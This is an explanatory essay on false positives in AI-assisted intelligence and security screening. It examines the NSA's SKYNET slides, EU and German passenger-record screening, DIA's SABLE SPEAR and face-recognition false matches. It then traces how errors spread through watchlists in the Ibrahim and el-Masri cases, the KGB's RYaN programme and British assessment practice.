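Of the 500 selectors, 21 were already tasked, about 33 times as many as random choice would have produced. This is decent evidence that the software had found a real pattern, but it falls well short of showing that the software could find couriers, because the NSA puts people under surveillance for many reasons. If the figure for random choice came from the same 55 million selectors, about 70,000 of them were already tasked, and those cannot all have belonged to couriers. It is also unclear from the slides whether the extra training examples were among the 21. If they were, the software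 was partly finding phones it had already learned to recognise. The other 479 selectors were not tasked, so the count does not help to tell whether they belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers.

### What seven couriers can establish

Seven examples are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. If the software found four of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 18% to 90%. If it found all seven, the interval would still run from 59% to 100%. Ish and colleagues warn that even in a test of 100 images, a measured accuracy of 72% might have a range from 62.5% to 80%.

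In the example with 1,000 couriers and 4,400 false alerts, this uncertainty alone would put the precision between 4% and 17%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the seven as a random sample of all couriers. They were the ones the NSA had already found, and some may have worked together or owned more than one of the seven selectors. If so, leaving one out tests whether the software can find a courier who behaves like the other six. A more careful courier, or one from a different network, might behave nothing like them.

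The extra training examples have a similar problem. The researchers chose them partly because of their travel patterns, so software trained on them may have become better at recognising those patterns without becoming better at recognising couriers.

The false-alarm rate of 0.008% comes from a test on 100,000 selectors, so it represents only eight false alarms. A few more or fewer would change the estimate for Pakistan by thousands. Some of the eight may have been real couriers. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million, a random 100,000 would include about two of them, and the software would probably flag one. This makes little difference to the total.

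Another of the researchers' measures, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse with the extra examples, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. It scores each held-out courier as one divided by their place in the ranking, so fifth place scores 1/5, and averages the scores. The NSA researchers' closing slide nevertheless lists the new version's 0.008% false-alarm rate next to the old version's 1/10. With only seven couriers, one slipping a few places could cause a change like this, so neither figure is a good reason to prefer one version.

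### The journalist

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau. He probably owned the selector with the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide doesn't show that he was the top match in all of Pakistan, as some accounts have claimed.

The slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and also mentions the job at Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either organisation and later sued the US government. The Intercept (2015), which revealed the slide, reported that Zaidan's career had focused on the Taliban and al-Qaeda and included an interview with Osama bin Laden. It noted that the NSA's evidence seemed to reflect ordinary contact with sources. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015), a press freedom group, pointed out that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants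 and warned that treating such work as evidence of terrorism could deter journalists from doing it.

The slide also has a watchlist number for Zaidan, which suggests that someone had already listed the journalist, so we can't conclude that the software alone labeled Zaidan a terrorist. In a follow-up, The Intercept called the basis for the designation unclear. The earlier listing makes the case worse in one respect, because if that suspicion was mistaken, the high score would have looked like independent confirmation of it. The score may have reflected only that a reporter who meets militants travels rather like a person who carries their messages.

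### Did SKYNET kill innocent people?

In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup published an Ars Technica article about the slides, headlined "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people". Their main expert was Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Two days later, Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the slides showed a preliminary search for leads and contained no link to a kill list. In the blog post *Bureaucratic Agency*, Gerwitz (2016) compared the two articles, welcomed Robbins's calmer account and thought the Ars Technica headline sensationalist.

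Ball's technical criticism, which is separate from the claim about deaths, was that the NSA's methods were "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes Ball's explanation that there were very few known terrorists, and that if the NSA tested the software on the records it had trained on, the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit".

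The slides show that the researchers held out each of the seven couriers in turn and tested the software on the one it hadn't been trained on, so Nextgov is wrong to suggest that they did no testing on new data. But the slides don't make clear whether the researchers also used separate sets of ordinary selectors for training and testing. This matters because a random forest can nearly memorise its training examples. If the software had been trained to treat these 100,000 selectors as harmless, it would raise few false alarms about them and perhaps many more about the rest of Pakistan.

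The researchers had scores for all 55 million selectors, so they could have checked this by counting how many passed the threshold. A count of a few thousand would have supported the 0.008% figure, and a few hundred thousand would have refuted it. The slides don't include that count. So Ball's objection is too strong as a description of how the researchers treated the couriers, but the conclusion that nobody should rely on these error rates seems right.

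The claim about deaths is much weaker. For 4,400 or 99,000 false alerts to have led to thousands of innocent deaths, the NSA would have had to apply the test threshold to the whole country and pass the results to the people who chose drone targets, and those people would have had to act on them without discovering the errors. The slides contain no evidence of any of these steps. The estimate of 2,500 to 4,000 deaths that Privacy International repeats also covers the period from 2004, eight years before the presentation. In that presentation, the researchers still called their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done.

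The Guardian was therefore right about what the slides show. But they don't show what the NSA did with the software after June 2012, and the word "preliminary" is slightly too reassuring for a program that had already scored 55 million selectors. The agency may have dropped the project, used it only to suggest phones for an analyst to look at, or built it into something more dangerous. Finding 21 tasked selectors in 500 might be a respectable result if the software only suggested phones to analysts, but a precision of 10% would be monstrous for choosing whom to kill, and the slides don't establish that the precision was even that high.

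### Screening airline passengers

SKYNET's precision is unknown because nobody has published the results of checking its alerts. The European Union has published such figures for air travel. Airlines send booking details, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each member state. Software compares these with police databases and with patterns that officials associate with crime, such as a longer and more expensive route than an ordinary traveller would choose. Staff must then review every match.

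Most matches fail the human review. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) said that "at least five out of six" people identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The court still accepted the system as a suitable way to fight terrorism and serious crime, provided that the review works properly.

The court took its figure from a working document by the European Commission (2020), which supports it only approximately:

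| Year | Passengers flagged by software | Passengers remaining after review | Share of matches rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

Five out of six is 83%, so the 2019 figure is slightly lower than the court's wording implies. "More than four in five" would have been correct for both years.

The Commission used the same numbers to argue that the system is well targeted, since it leaves more than 99% of passengers alone. Both descriptions are fair. If the reviewers were right, the software wrongly flagged about 0.48% of all passengers in 2019, which is a low false-positive rate. But only about 19% of its flags were correct (its precision), because so few passengers were of any interest to the police.

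Even 19% is only an estimate of precision, because a match that passes review may still be wrong. The passenger may merely share a name and date of birth with a wanted person, or may have an innocent reason for an odd route. Reviewers may also reject some correct matches. The figures also omit criminals whom the software never flagged.

More recent figures from Germany look better. According to *BKA*, a heise online article about the federal criminal police, the software produced 207,409 matches with databases and 6,831 with patterns in 2024. After review, officials upheld about 42% of these (89,982) and rejected the other 58%. Germany in 2024 may have used different databases and review standards from the EU as a whole in 2019, so the difference between their figures isn't evidence that the technology has improved.

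The 89,982 cases led to 1,525 arrests, fewer than 2%. But an arrest wasn't always the aim. Many of the other matches led to surveillance or helped the authorities find out where someone was living. About 67,000 came from searches for objects, and the government had not evaluated the results of those.

heise online divides the arrests by all 548 million booking records and calls the success rate very low. This is a poor measure of the software, since even a perfect system would arrest almost nobody if almost nobody on the planes was wanted. It says more about whether the scheme is worth its cost and the intrusion on everybody else's privacy. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out, the EU court never said how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate.

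The published totals also combine two very different kinds of search. Almost 97% of the German matches came from databases, where the software mainly checks whether a passenger or document is the one the police are looking for. The pattern searches are much more like SKYNET, because they try to find suspects nobody has identified yet. The German figures don't show how many of those 6,831 matches remained after the review.

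## What else causes false positives?

Because threats are rare, even a good detector can raise many false alerts. Other causes, which would exist even if threats were common, explain why those alerts fall on a journalist rather than a shopkeeper, and why a system that passed its tests gets worse a year later.

### SABLE SPEAR

The 2019 study that found so many new suspects in the fentanyl trade was SABLE SPEAR, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) project. Officials have described it in unusual detail. Brian Drake, who led it, said it drew on 43 million websites, 8 million cargo receipts, a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources (Defense One, *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids*, 2019). Craig Dudley, a DIA division chief, wrote a fuller account for the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2021).

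DIA analysts asked a small Silicon Valley company to map the networks that distribute illicit fentanyl, using only open sources. They told the company which datasets and patterns might matter. Four months later, it presented a list with many more companies and people than the analysts had, and ten times as many illicit activities. The DIA had told the company to show its evidence, so the analysts could check the results. They judged some of the entities to be false positives, and their corrections helped fix the part of the software that had made the mistakes.

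Dudley doesn't say how many errors there were, but the project could have been worthwhile even with many. Suppose the analysts had found 100 traffickers and the software named 500 people. If only 40% of those names were right, the software would have found 200 traffickers, twice as many as the analysts, but it would also have named 300 innocent people. Naming innocent people matters more when the list is shared outside the agency, and Fortune (2024) reports that US officials shared the results with the Chinese authorities and urged a crackdown.

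### Proxies

Babuta and colleagues quote Andrew Parker, then the outgoing head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that "technology and data will never tell us what is going on in people's heads". A detector therefore has to use proxies, which are measurable things that tend to accompany what the agency cares about. SKYNET used travel and calling patterns as a proxy for carrying al-Qaeda's messages. But some harmless people have the same patterns for a different reason, as the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan probably did. Aid workers also travel to places where militants operate, and some need to talk to the militants.

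An average false-positive rate can hide this problem. At SKYNET's best measured rate, about 4,400 of Pakistan's 55 million phone selectors would have set off a false alert. Suppose 2,000 of the 55 million belonged to reporters, aid workers and their drivers, and the software flagged half of them. This group would have a false-positive rate of 50%, more than 6,000 times the average, and would account for nearly a quarter of false alerts.

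SABLE SPEAR also used proxies. Drake called it a "strong indicator of denial and deception" if satellite pictures showed a vacant field at a company's address. It probably is, since honest businesses usually want customers to find them. But a company would look the same if its address contained a typing error or its building went up after the picture was taken.

Dudley cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that machine learning works almost entirely by association. Software can learn that false addresses and drug dealing go together without learning why, so it cannot recognise a case where the usual reason doesn't apply. People can often recognise such cases. An analyst who knows Zaidan is a journalist, for example, has an innocent explanation for his travel, but SKYNET's software had only phone records.

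### Labels that record suspicion

A detector learns from examples that somebody has labelled as threats or as harmless. Intelligence agencies seldom know for certain what people have done, so their labels often record what somebody suspected, as when the SKYNET researchers took phone numbers from reports that contained the word "courier". Software trained on such labels learns to predict whom the agency will suspect.

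Testing may not reveal the problem, because the labels on the test examples usually come from the same source. If 30% of the people an agency has labelled as militants are innocent, software that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 100% for precision in the test, but its true precision would be 70%.

SABLE SPEAR's "criminality index" gave people a higher score if they had posted more advertisements for fentanyl, or had allegedly broken more kinds of criminal law. This is a sensible way to find the biggest dealers if the advertisements are genuine. But a swindler who takes the money and never sends any drugs might score as highly as a real dealer, and so might an undercover police officer. Dudley writes that the index allowed agencies to select people "not for extensive investigation, but for validation and arrest". Avoiding false positives then depends on the validation, because nobody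 has proved any of the offences that the index counts.

### Feedback

Many systems keep learning from the results of their own alerts. This is useful when somebody finds out whether each alert was correct, as with the analysts' corrections to SABLE SPEAR. But if a reviewer wrongly upholds an alert, an innocent person enters the training data as an example of a threat. The software will then flag more people who resemble that person, and the reviewer may uphold some of those alerts too.

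Feedback can mislead a system even if every investigation reaches the right answer, because the software receives data only on people who were investigated. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 residents, of whom 100 are smugglers. The police investigate 600 random people in Northtown and 300 in Southtown, and find six smugglers in Northtown and three in Southtown. Software trained on those totals will estimate that smuggling is twice as common in Northtown. If it then directs all of the next 900 investigations there, the police will find nine smugglers in Northtown and none in Southtown, which will seem to confirm the estimate.

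The feedback has moved all the false positives to one town without increasing their number, since the police investigate 891 innocent people in each round. The police could have avoided this by comparing smugglers found *per investigation*, which was 1% in both towns, and by continuing to investigate a few people in Southtown.

SABLE SPEAR's feedback had gaps too. Drake said the project was producing more targets than the police could act on, so many of the names probably never went through a full investigation. The software could learn from mistakes that analysts noticed at their desks, but not from cases where an honest company looked guilty to the analysts as well.

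### Changes after training

A detector learns from past data, so its measured error rates apply only while conditions stay similar. Engineers call the gradual loss of accuracy *drift*. If couriers learn that an agency is tracking their phones, they may change their habits, and the detector will miss more of them. False positives increase when harmless people change their habits. For example, if a flood drove a million Pakistanis from their homes, a detector that associates unusual travel with couriers might flag thousands of them. The official false-positive rate would not reflect these errors until somebody repeated the test.

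Physical conditions such as snow may also cause false positives. Maven is a US military system that looks for targets in images. According to reports cited by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, in 2024 it correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% of the time in snow. These are detection rates, not false-positive rates, but software that often fails to recognise tanks in snow may well mistake other things for tanks too.

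An agency can watch for drift by tracking how many alerts a system raises. A sudden jump on the day of a flood is easy to explain, but a slow rise over two years could mean either that the detector is getting worse or that the threat is growing.

### Linking the wrong records

Software often has to match records from different databases before it can assess a person, and a wrong match can cause a false positive. A man may appear in one database under a phone number, in another under a passport number and in a third under a name transliterated from Arabic. If the software links his records to someone else's, it can attribute that person's activities to him, even if every record is accurate. The same error can occur when his brother borrows his phone.

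Even a full name and a date of birth may not identify a single person. If 100,000 men have the same name and were born on random days over 50 years, each shares his date of birth with about five of the others. If officials write "1 January" for everyone who doesn't know his birthday, hundreds or thousands of these men could share a recorded date of birth.

SABLE SPEAR linked websites by their code. Drake explained that web developers are "generally pretty lazy" and reuse the same combination of tools, so the combination can reveal that five apparently separate sites belong to one network. This inference may often be right, but the code is direct evidence only that the sites had the same developer. If a developer built sites for a drug dealer and four honest chemical companies, all five sites could look like parts of a criminal network.

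Errors also accumulate along a chain of links. Software might connect a dealer to a website, the website to a phone number, the number to a company, the company to a director and the director to a home address. If each link has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 77% chance. Network diagrams usually don't show this uncertainty, because they draw every link as the same solid line.

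### Chance matches in large databases

A bigger database is more likely to include the right person, but it also includes more people who could match by chance. This is easiest to see in face recognition, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes extensive tests of it.

Suppose that an agency searches for a face that isn't in its database. The software compares the face with each of the *N* people who are, and each comparison has a small probability *f* of producing a false match. The expected number of false matches is then simply

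> expected false matches = N × f

If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of them goes wrong is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

> 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is much smaller than 1, the two formulas give almost the same answer, so NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses the first as a shortcut for the second.

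In its tests of software that compares two faces at a time, NIST uses a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST's largest test of database searches covers 12 million people, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells such software, reports. Combining the two figures shows what would happen if somebody used the first setting for the second job:

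| People in database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

A sensible operator would use a much stricter threshold for the largest database. To keep the chance of a false match at 0.1% per search of 12 million people, the error rate per comparison would have to be about one in 12 billion. In results from July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per search. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), which reports this result, doesn't give the database size. NIST also notes that the formulas don't fit all software, because some programs adjust their scores so that a larger database doesn't produce more false positives.

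The number of false matches also depends on who is in the database. Software confuses people of the same sex, age and origin more often than people who differ. Suppose that a watchlist contains 90,000 people from one region and 10,000 from another, and that *f* is one in a million for two people from the same region and one in 100 million for two people from different regions. An innocent traveller from the first region would get 0.09 false matches per search on average, and one from the second about 0.011. The software is equally accurate for both regions, but travellers from the first get eight times as many false matches because more people on the watchlist look like them.

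When police use face recognition in public places, the share of alerts that are false can vary widely. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites 15 uses by the South Wales Police at public events, which found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were false. Dietterich attributes this to the low threshold needed to catch every wanted person. A 2026 trial by the Western Australia Police scanned more than 905,000 faces, and only eight of the 209 alerts, or about 4%, were wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*.

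The software has improved. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports that the best program missed 24% of people in footage of a sports arena in 2015 and 3% in 2024, with the same number of false positives. An operator can use this improvement to identify more people or to raise fewer false alarms. But the Welsh and Australian police may also have used different thresholds, watchlists and cameras, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

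Police investigators often search without a threshold and look at the most similar faces. One reason is that in at least 5% of images, programs often put the right person first, but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one (NIST, 2019). But a search without a threshold always returns a top result, even when the culprit isn't in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) connects false arrests with this situation.

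In a large database, the top result will also look convincing, even when it is the wrong person. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research which found that as a database grows, the best innocent lookalikes score higher, while true matches score about the same. In 2025, police in Jacksonville, Florida, were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car. Their software returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match", though he lived 400 miles away and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent nearly three months in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The 85% is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person, which also depends on how many other people the software searched through.

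The police also showed Richardson's picture to two witnesses in a photo lineup. The lineup was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had matched Richardson for looking like the culprit, and a witness might well pick him for the same reason. His address was better evidence, because a chance lookalike from a national database will usually live far from the crime, as Richardson did, while a real culprit often lives nearby.

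*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* proposes another check for databases that hold several photos of each person. If the top result is the right person, that person's other photos should also rank near the top. If one photo ranks first and the others are far down the list, the match is more likely to be a coincidence.

### Deliberate false alarms

An opponent who knows roughly what triggers a detector can cause false alarms on purpose. One aim may be to overwhelm the analysts. Suppose a system normally raises 65 alerts a day, 16 of them about real threats, and the analysts have time to check exactly 65. If an opponent causes another 585 false alerts a day, the analysts can check only a tenth of the total. The software still detects all 16 real threats, but the analysts will find only one or two of them unless they can tell which alerts look most serious.

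The opponent may also want to discredit the system. After a month of false alarms, managers may raise the threshold or switch the detector off, and officers may stop taking the alerts seriously. Filtering out alerts that resemble the decoys would save time, but the opponent could then avoid detection by making a real operation look like a decoy.

Deception can produce false positives even when that isn't its purpose. Drake expected drug traffickers to hide by planting false information in any dataset that might expose them. But a false address may belong to somebody else, who then looks like a trafficker to the software.

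## How does a false positive become a decision?

A false alert usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it. Each has to summarise what came before, and doubts are among the first things they leave out. A middling score on an analyst's screen may have become the words "terrorist associate" by the time an official decides whether someone can board a plane.

### From a score to a boarding gate

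Take the taxi dispatcher who phoned a bomb-maker five times to say that the car was outside. Suppose that software gives the dispatcher's number a score of 74, just above its threshold of 70, and that one in ten numbers with such a score belongs to an accomplice. This is how the record might change as it travels:

| Step | What the record contains | What has gone missing | Who could still stop the error |
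|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "74 out of 100" | How often such scores are wrong | The analyst, by looking up whose number it is |
| Analyst's note | "Possible accomplice, five calls in a week" | The score, and how close it was to the threshold | A supervisor who asks about innocent explanations |
| Report | "Linked to bomb-maker's network" | The word "possible", and the fact that the link is only a few calls | A reader who asks how the agency knows |
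| Shared database | Name, date of birth, "terrorist associate" | The reasoning in the report | The staff who accept or refuse new entries |
| Partner agency | "Terrorist associate, according to an ally" | The ally's sources | An officer who asks the ally for the evidence |
| Action | "Refuse boarding" | Everything else | The officer at the gate, in theory |

Everyone in this example may have behaved reasonably. Analysts keep their notes short because readers are busy, and agencies protect their sources by hiding them even from allies. But the analyst who could clear the dispatcher in five minutes has no say in what happens at the airport, and the officer at the gate, who could let the dispatcher fly, doesn't know that the whole case rests on five phone calls.

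Agencies can also reuse an alert for a purpose that needs much stronger evidence. A 10% chance of finding an accomplice is ample reason to look up a phone number but a poor reason to ban someone from flying. If the database stores a label without a probability, an official who later finds the label can't tell which standard the alert met.

The chance of correcting the mistake afterwards depends on the action. Officers who put the dispatcher under surveillance will hear many work calls about taxis and may realize what happened. If the dispatcher is banned from traveling, they at least learn that something is wrong. Detention gives the dispatcher a chance to explain, but interrogators may expect a real terrorist to tell the same story. After an air strike, such as those Israel planned with the help of its Lavender targeting software, it is too late to correct the mistake.

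### One source counted twice

People who doubt an alert often look for a second source. This works well if the second source got its information independently. In *circular corroboration*, the second source got it from the first. For example, an agency might put the dispatcher on a list and share the entry with an ally. A year later, the agency's analysts search the ally's database, find the dispatcher there and conclude that the ally also suspects the dispatcher.

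Suppose that 1 in 100 of the people an agency is checking is a real threat, and that a source names half of the real threats and 5% of the harmless people. A report from this source multiplies the odds that the person named is a threat by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 9%. If a second source of the same quality independently names the same person, the odds rise to 100:99, or 50%. If the second source copied the first, the probability is still 9%.

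| Reports naming the person | Probability of a threat if all are independent | Probability if all are copies of one report |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 9% |

An analyst who mistakes four copies for four sources will be almost certain about someone who is probably harmless.

Even a small risk that one source copied the other makes their agreement much weaker evidence. A 10% chance that the second source merely repeated the first lowers the probability that they have the right person from 50% to 28%. A 50% chance lowers it to 13%, hardly better than with one source. Independent sources would rarely pick the same innocent person, so when two sources do, copying is a likely explanation.

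Agencies could guard against this by giving every alert a permanent reference number and keeping it on every copy. Software could then count how many separate alerts a file is based on. But an agency may remove this sort of information before it shares a report, because the report's origin could expose a secret source.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

The next two cases began with human mistakes, not AI. They are useful because official documents record what happened afterwards, and a false alert from an AI system could spread through the same databases and agencies.

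Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University in November 2004 when Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent, nominated her for several US watchlists. The judge in her lawsuit found that Kelley had filled in the form backwards, ticking the lists he wanted her on when he was supposed to tick the ones she should *not* be on (*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, Alsup, 2014). He had unintentionally put her on the no-fly list.

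The nomination went into the Terrorist Screening Database, which exports names to lists that other departments and some foreign governments use. When Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005 to fly to a conference, the airline had to refuse her, and its staff called the police. Officers handcuffed her and held her for about two hours, although they had no grounds for a criminal complaint.

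Officials soon realised that she didn't belong on the no-fly list and took her off. But they left her in the central database, on a list for extra airport screening and in the State Department's visa database. The day after her arrest, a visa official wrote an email about a stack of visas that the department planned to revoke, including hers. The FBI entries behind them contained "virtually no derogatory information". To find out more, someone would have had to phone each FBI agent. The visa office felt it had no time for that, so it decided that the opening of an investigation was enough reason to revoke a visa.

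The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. A week later, an official guessed that she would probably qualify for a new one, and explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". Kelley's wrongly ticked boxes may have had nothing to do with the revocation. The FBI had opened an investigation to answer a question about Ibrahim, and the State Department acted as if the investigation had already found something against her.

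The various lists did not change together either. In December 2005 officials removed her from the screening list, but around the same time they added her to lists used by Canada and Australia. Nobody explained this at the trial. In February 2006 a government agent asked for her to be removed from every list because the case was closed and she had no link to terrorism. Officials removed her from the central database that September, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May.

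Alsup compared this kind of information to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Correcting the central database did not automatically correct copies that other departments had already received, so he ordered the government to search every linked database for the 2004 mistake. The staff who handled complaints were unlikely to find it, because they worked from existing records and did no fresh investigation. Kelley himself learned of the mistake only in 2013, when lawyers questioned him for the lawsuit.

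The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim had never been a threat. But the form did not cause all her trouble. Officials refused her visas in 2009 and 2013 because of different, classified information. Alsup read the information and thought it justified the refusals if it was accurate. He pointed out that the law also bars some people who are not dangerous themselves.

### Khaled el-Masri

Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent, took a bus to Macedonia on the last day of 2003. Border officers suspected that his new passport was a forgery. According to the German broadcaster DW, he was actually arrested because he shared a name with an al-Qaeda suspect.

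The judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in *El-Masri v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012) quotes an inquiry by Dick Marty, a Swiss senator. Macedonian officials told Marty that they had checked with Interpol, found no warrant and let el-Masri go. But a confidential source told him that Macedonia's intelligence service had sent the CIA a description of el-Masri and asked whether he had contacts with terrorists. According to the source, the CIA checked its files, answered yes and asked the Macedonians to hold him. El-Masri said that the Macedonians kept him in a hotel for 23 days before the CIA flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan.

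If the source was right, the CIA, an ally the Macedonians had good reason to trust, gave them its conclusion and perhaps none of the evidence. The CIA had a man whom a foreign service had already stopped as suspicious. Each service could easily have taken the other's interest as confirmation.

The CIA inspector general's *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007) calls al-Masri's supposed connection to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan tenuous and circumstantial. Staff at Alec Station, the CIA's unit for pursuing Osama bin Laden, exaggerated what they knew when describing it to senior managers, who then approved his *rendition*, meaning his secret transfer to another country without a legal process.

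The CIA also applied a looser legal standard than the president had set. A presidential order allowed the agency to seize people who posed a continuing serious threat or were planning terrorist activities. In the cable approving el-Masri's rendition, the CIA claimed only that he knew things that could help to catch other people who posed such a threat. One CIA lawyer noticed this weakness and emailed colleagues about it, but the inspector general found no evidence that anyone replied.

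Examining the passport would have settled the border officers' original suspicion. But it ended up in an unopened box on an Alec Station officer's desk, and CIA experts did not look at it until early March 2004, when they found it was genuine.

By then, the officers holding el-Masri had also decided he was not a terrorist, and had told headquarters so in early February. Alec Station replied that the CIA was detaining him because it could not determine whether he had terrorist links. By that reasoning, the agency could hold almost anyone, since innocent people can seldom prove they have no such links. The two officers most responsible for the rendition insisted that they "knew" he was bad.

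Headquarters accepted in mid-March that it had no grounds to hold him, but officials argued for more than two months about how to send him home, partly because senior managers hoped to do so without telling the German government. He returned to Germany at the end of May. The CIA inspector general reported that he had lost about 50 pounds but found no evidence of physical abuse in CIA custody. The European court nevertheless held Macedonia responsible for his torture and ill-treatment, including after the handover to US officials, according to the Council of Europe's *ECHR rendition judgment* (2012).

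### The KGB's RYaN programme

A machine was involved in the Soviet Union's alarm about a possible Western nuclear attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers about RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for such an attack. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reviewed what American agencies had learned about the programme.

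RYaN included a computer model of the balance of power. The model was a database of about 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The Soviet Union was scored against the United States, which had a fixed value of 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 but would have preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would warn the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it was 45. The Politburo, the country's top leadership, reportedly received results once a month.

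The model measured strength, and KGB analysts assumed from the start that a much stronger America would be tempted to attack. Without that assumption, a low score could not mean that an attack was near. If the assumption was false, a better computer or more accurate figures on Soviet coal production would not have revealed it.

The KGB's spies were not an independent check on it either. Headquarters told its office in the United States to look for evidence of an imminent attack, and the office set up a large unit for this. Suppose that 100 lookouts each watch a different government building at night. In the days before an attack, 30% of the buildings would have their lights on late, compared with 10% on an ordinary night. One night, ten lookouts see lights and send a report, while the other 90 see none and don't report.

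If headquarters considers only the ten reports of lit buildings and treats them as independent, they seem about 59,000 times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is (ten 3s multiplied together). If it also counts the 90 dark buildings, the same night's evidence is more than 100,000 times as likely if no attack is coming, because ten lit buildings out of 100 is what headquarters should expect in peacetime. Headquarters can count the dark buildings only if the lookouts report them too.

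Other apparent confirmation may have had the same origin. PFIAB found that the intelligence services of the Soviet Union's allies had changed what they looked for because Soviet leaders were afraid, so a worrying report from Prague could have partly reflected Moscow's own fears. The United States may also have contributed, because some of the double agents it controlled gave the other side material about military plans that could suggest preparations for a first strike.

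US analysts wrote in 1988 that the model's results might have been one reason for the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. If so, the alarm was partly self-reinforcing, because the model made officials anxious and they demanded more signs of an attack.

It is uncertain how far this affected Soviet decisions. PFIAB believed that some leaders really were afraid, and suspected that a computer model appealed to them because nearly all had trained as engineers. But it called the model's influence on the Politburo unclear and found no evidence of military plans tied to the score. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support the account of RYaN by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected, and show that worries about war reached the Politburo in 1983. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* says that historians still disagree about the episode. RYaN is good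 evidence that an agency can build a warning system around its own fears, but the evidence that it nearly caused a war is much weaker.

### Telling ministers about uncertainty

The Iraq war did much to shape Britain's rules for intelligence reports. In 2004 a review by Lord Butler found that key judgements about Iraqi weapons had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. British analysts now have standard terms for how likely something is and how confident they are. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers and senior officials, wanted to know whether these terms were good enough for intelligence that comes partly from AI.

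*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also draws on an exercise in which 16 senior officials received results from an imaginary but plausible AI classifier and had to respond to a threat to an election.

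The officials were more suspicious of these results than they usually are of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used it to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from other sources.

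This is encouraging, but the officials knew that researchers were watching them, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behavior. Somebody who asks for ten more pieces of evidence in an exercise might not do so during an apparent attack. Asking for confirmation also helps only if the confirming source is independent. A report from a human informant may seem independent, but if officers questioned the informant about the dispatcher because of the AI alert, and the informant told them what they seemed to want to hear, the officials are still relying on the alert.

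The study also describes a process in which ministers receive less information about a model's uncertainty than analysts do. Analysts should have several measures of the model's performance, such as its precision and detection rate at different thresholds, and information about its training data. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence". The rating would help analysts choose the standard terms that a minister reads.

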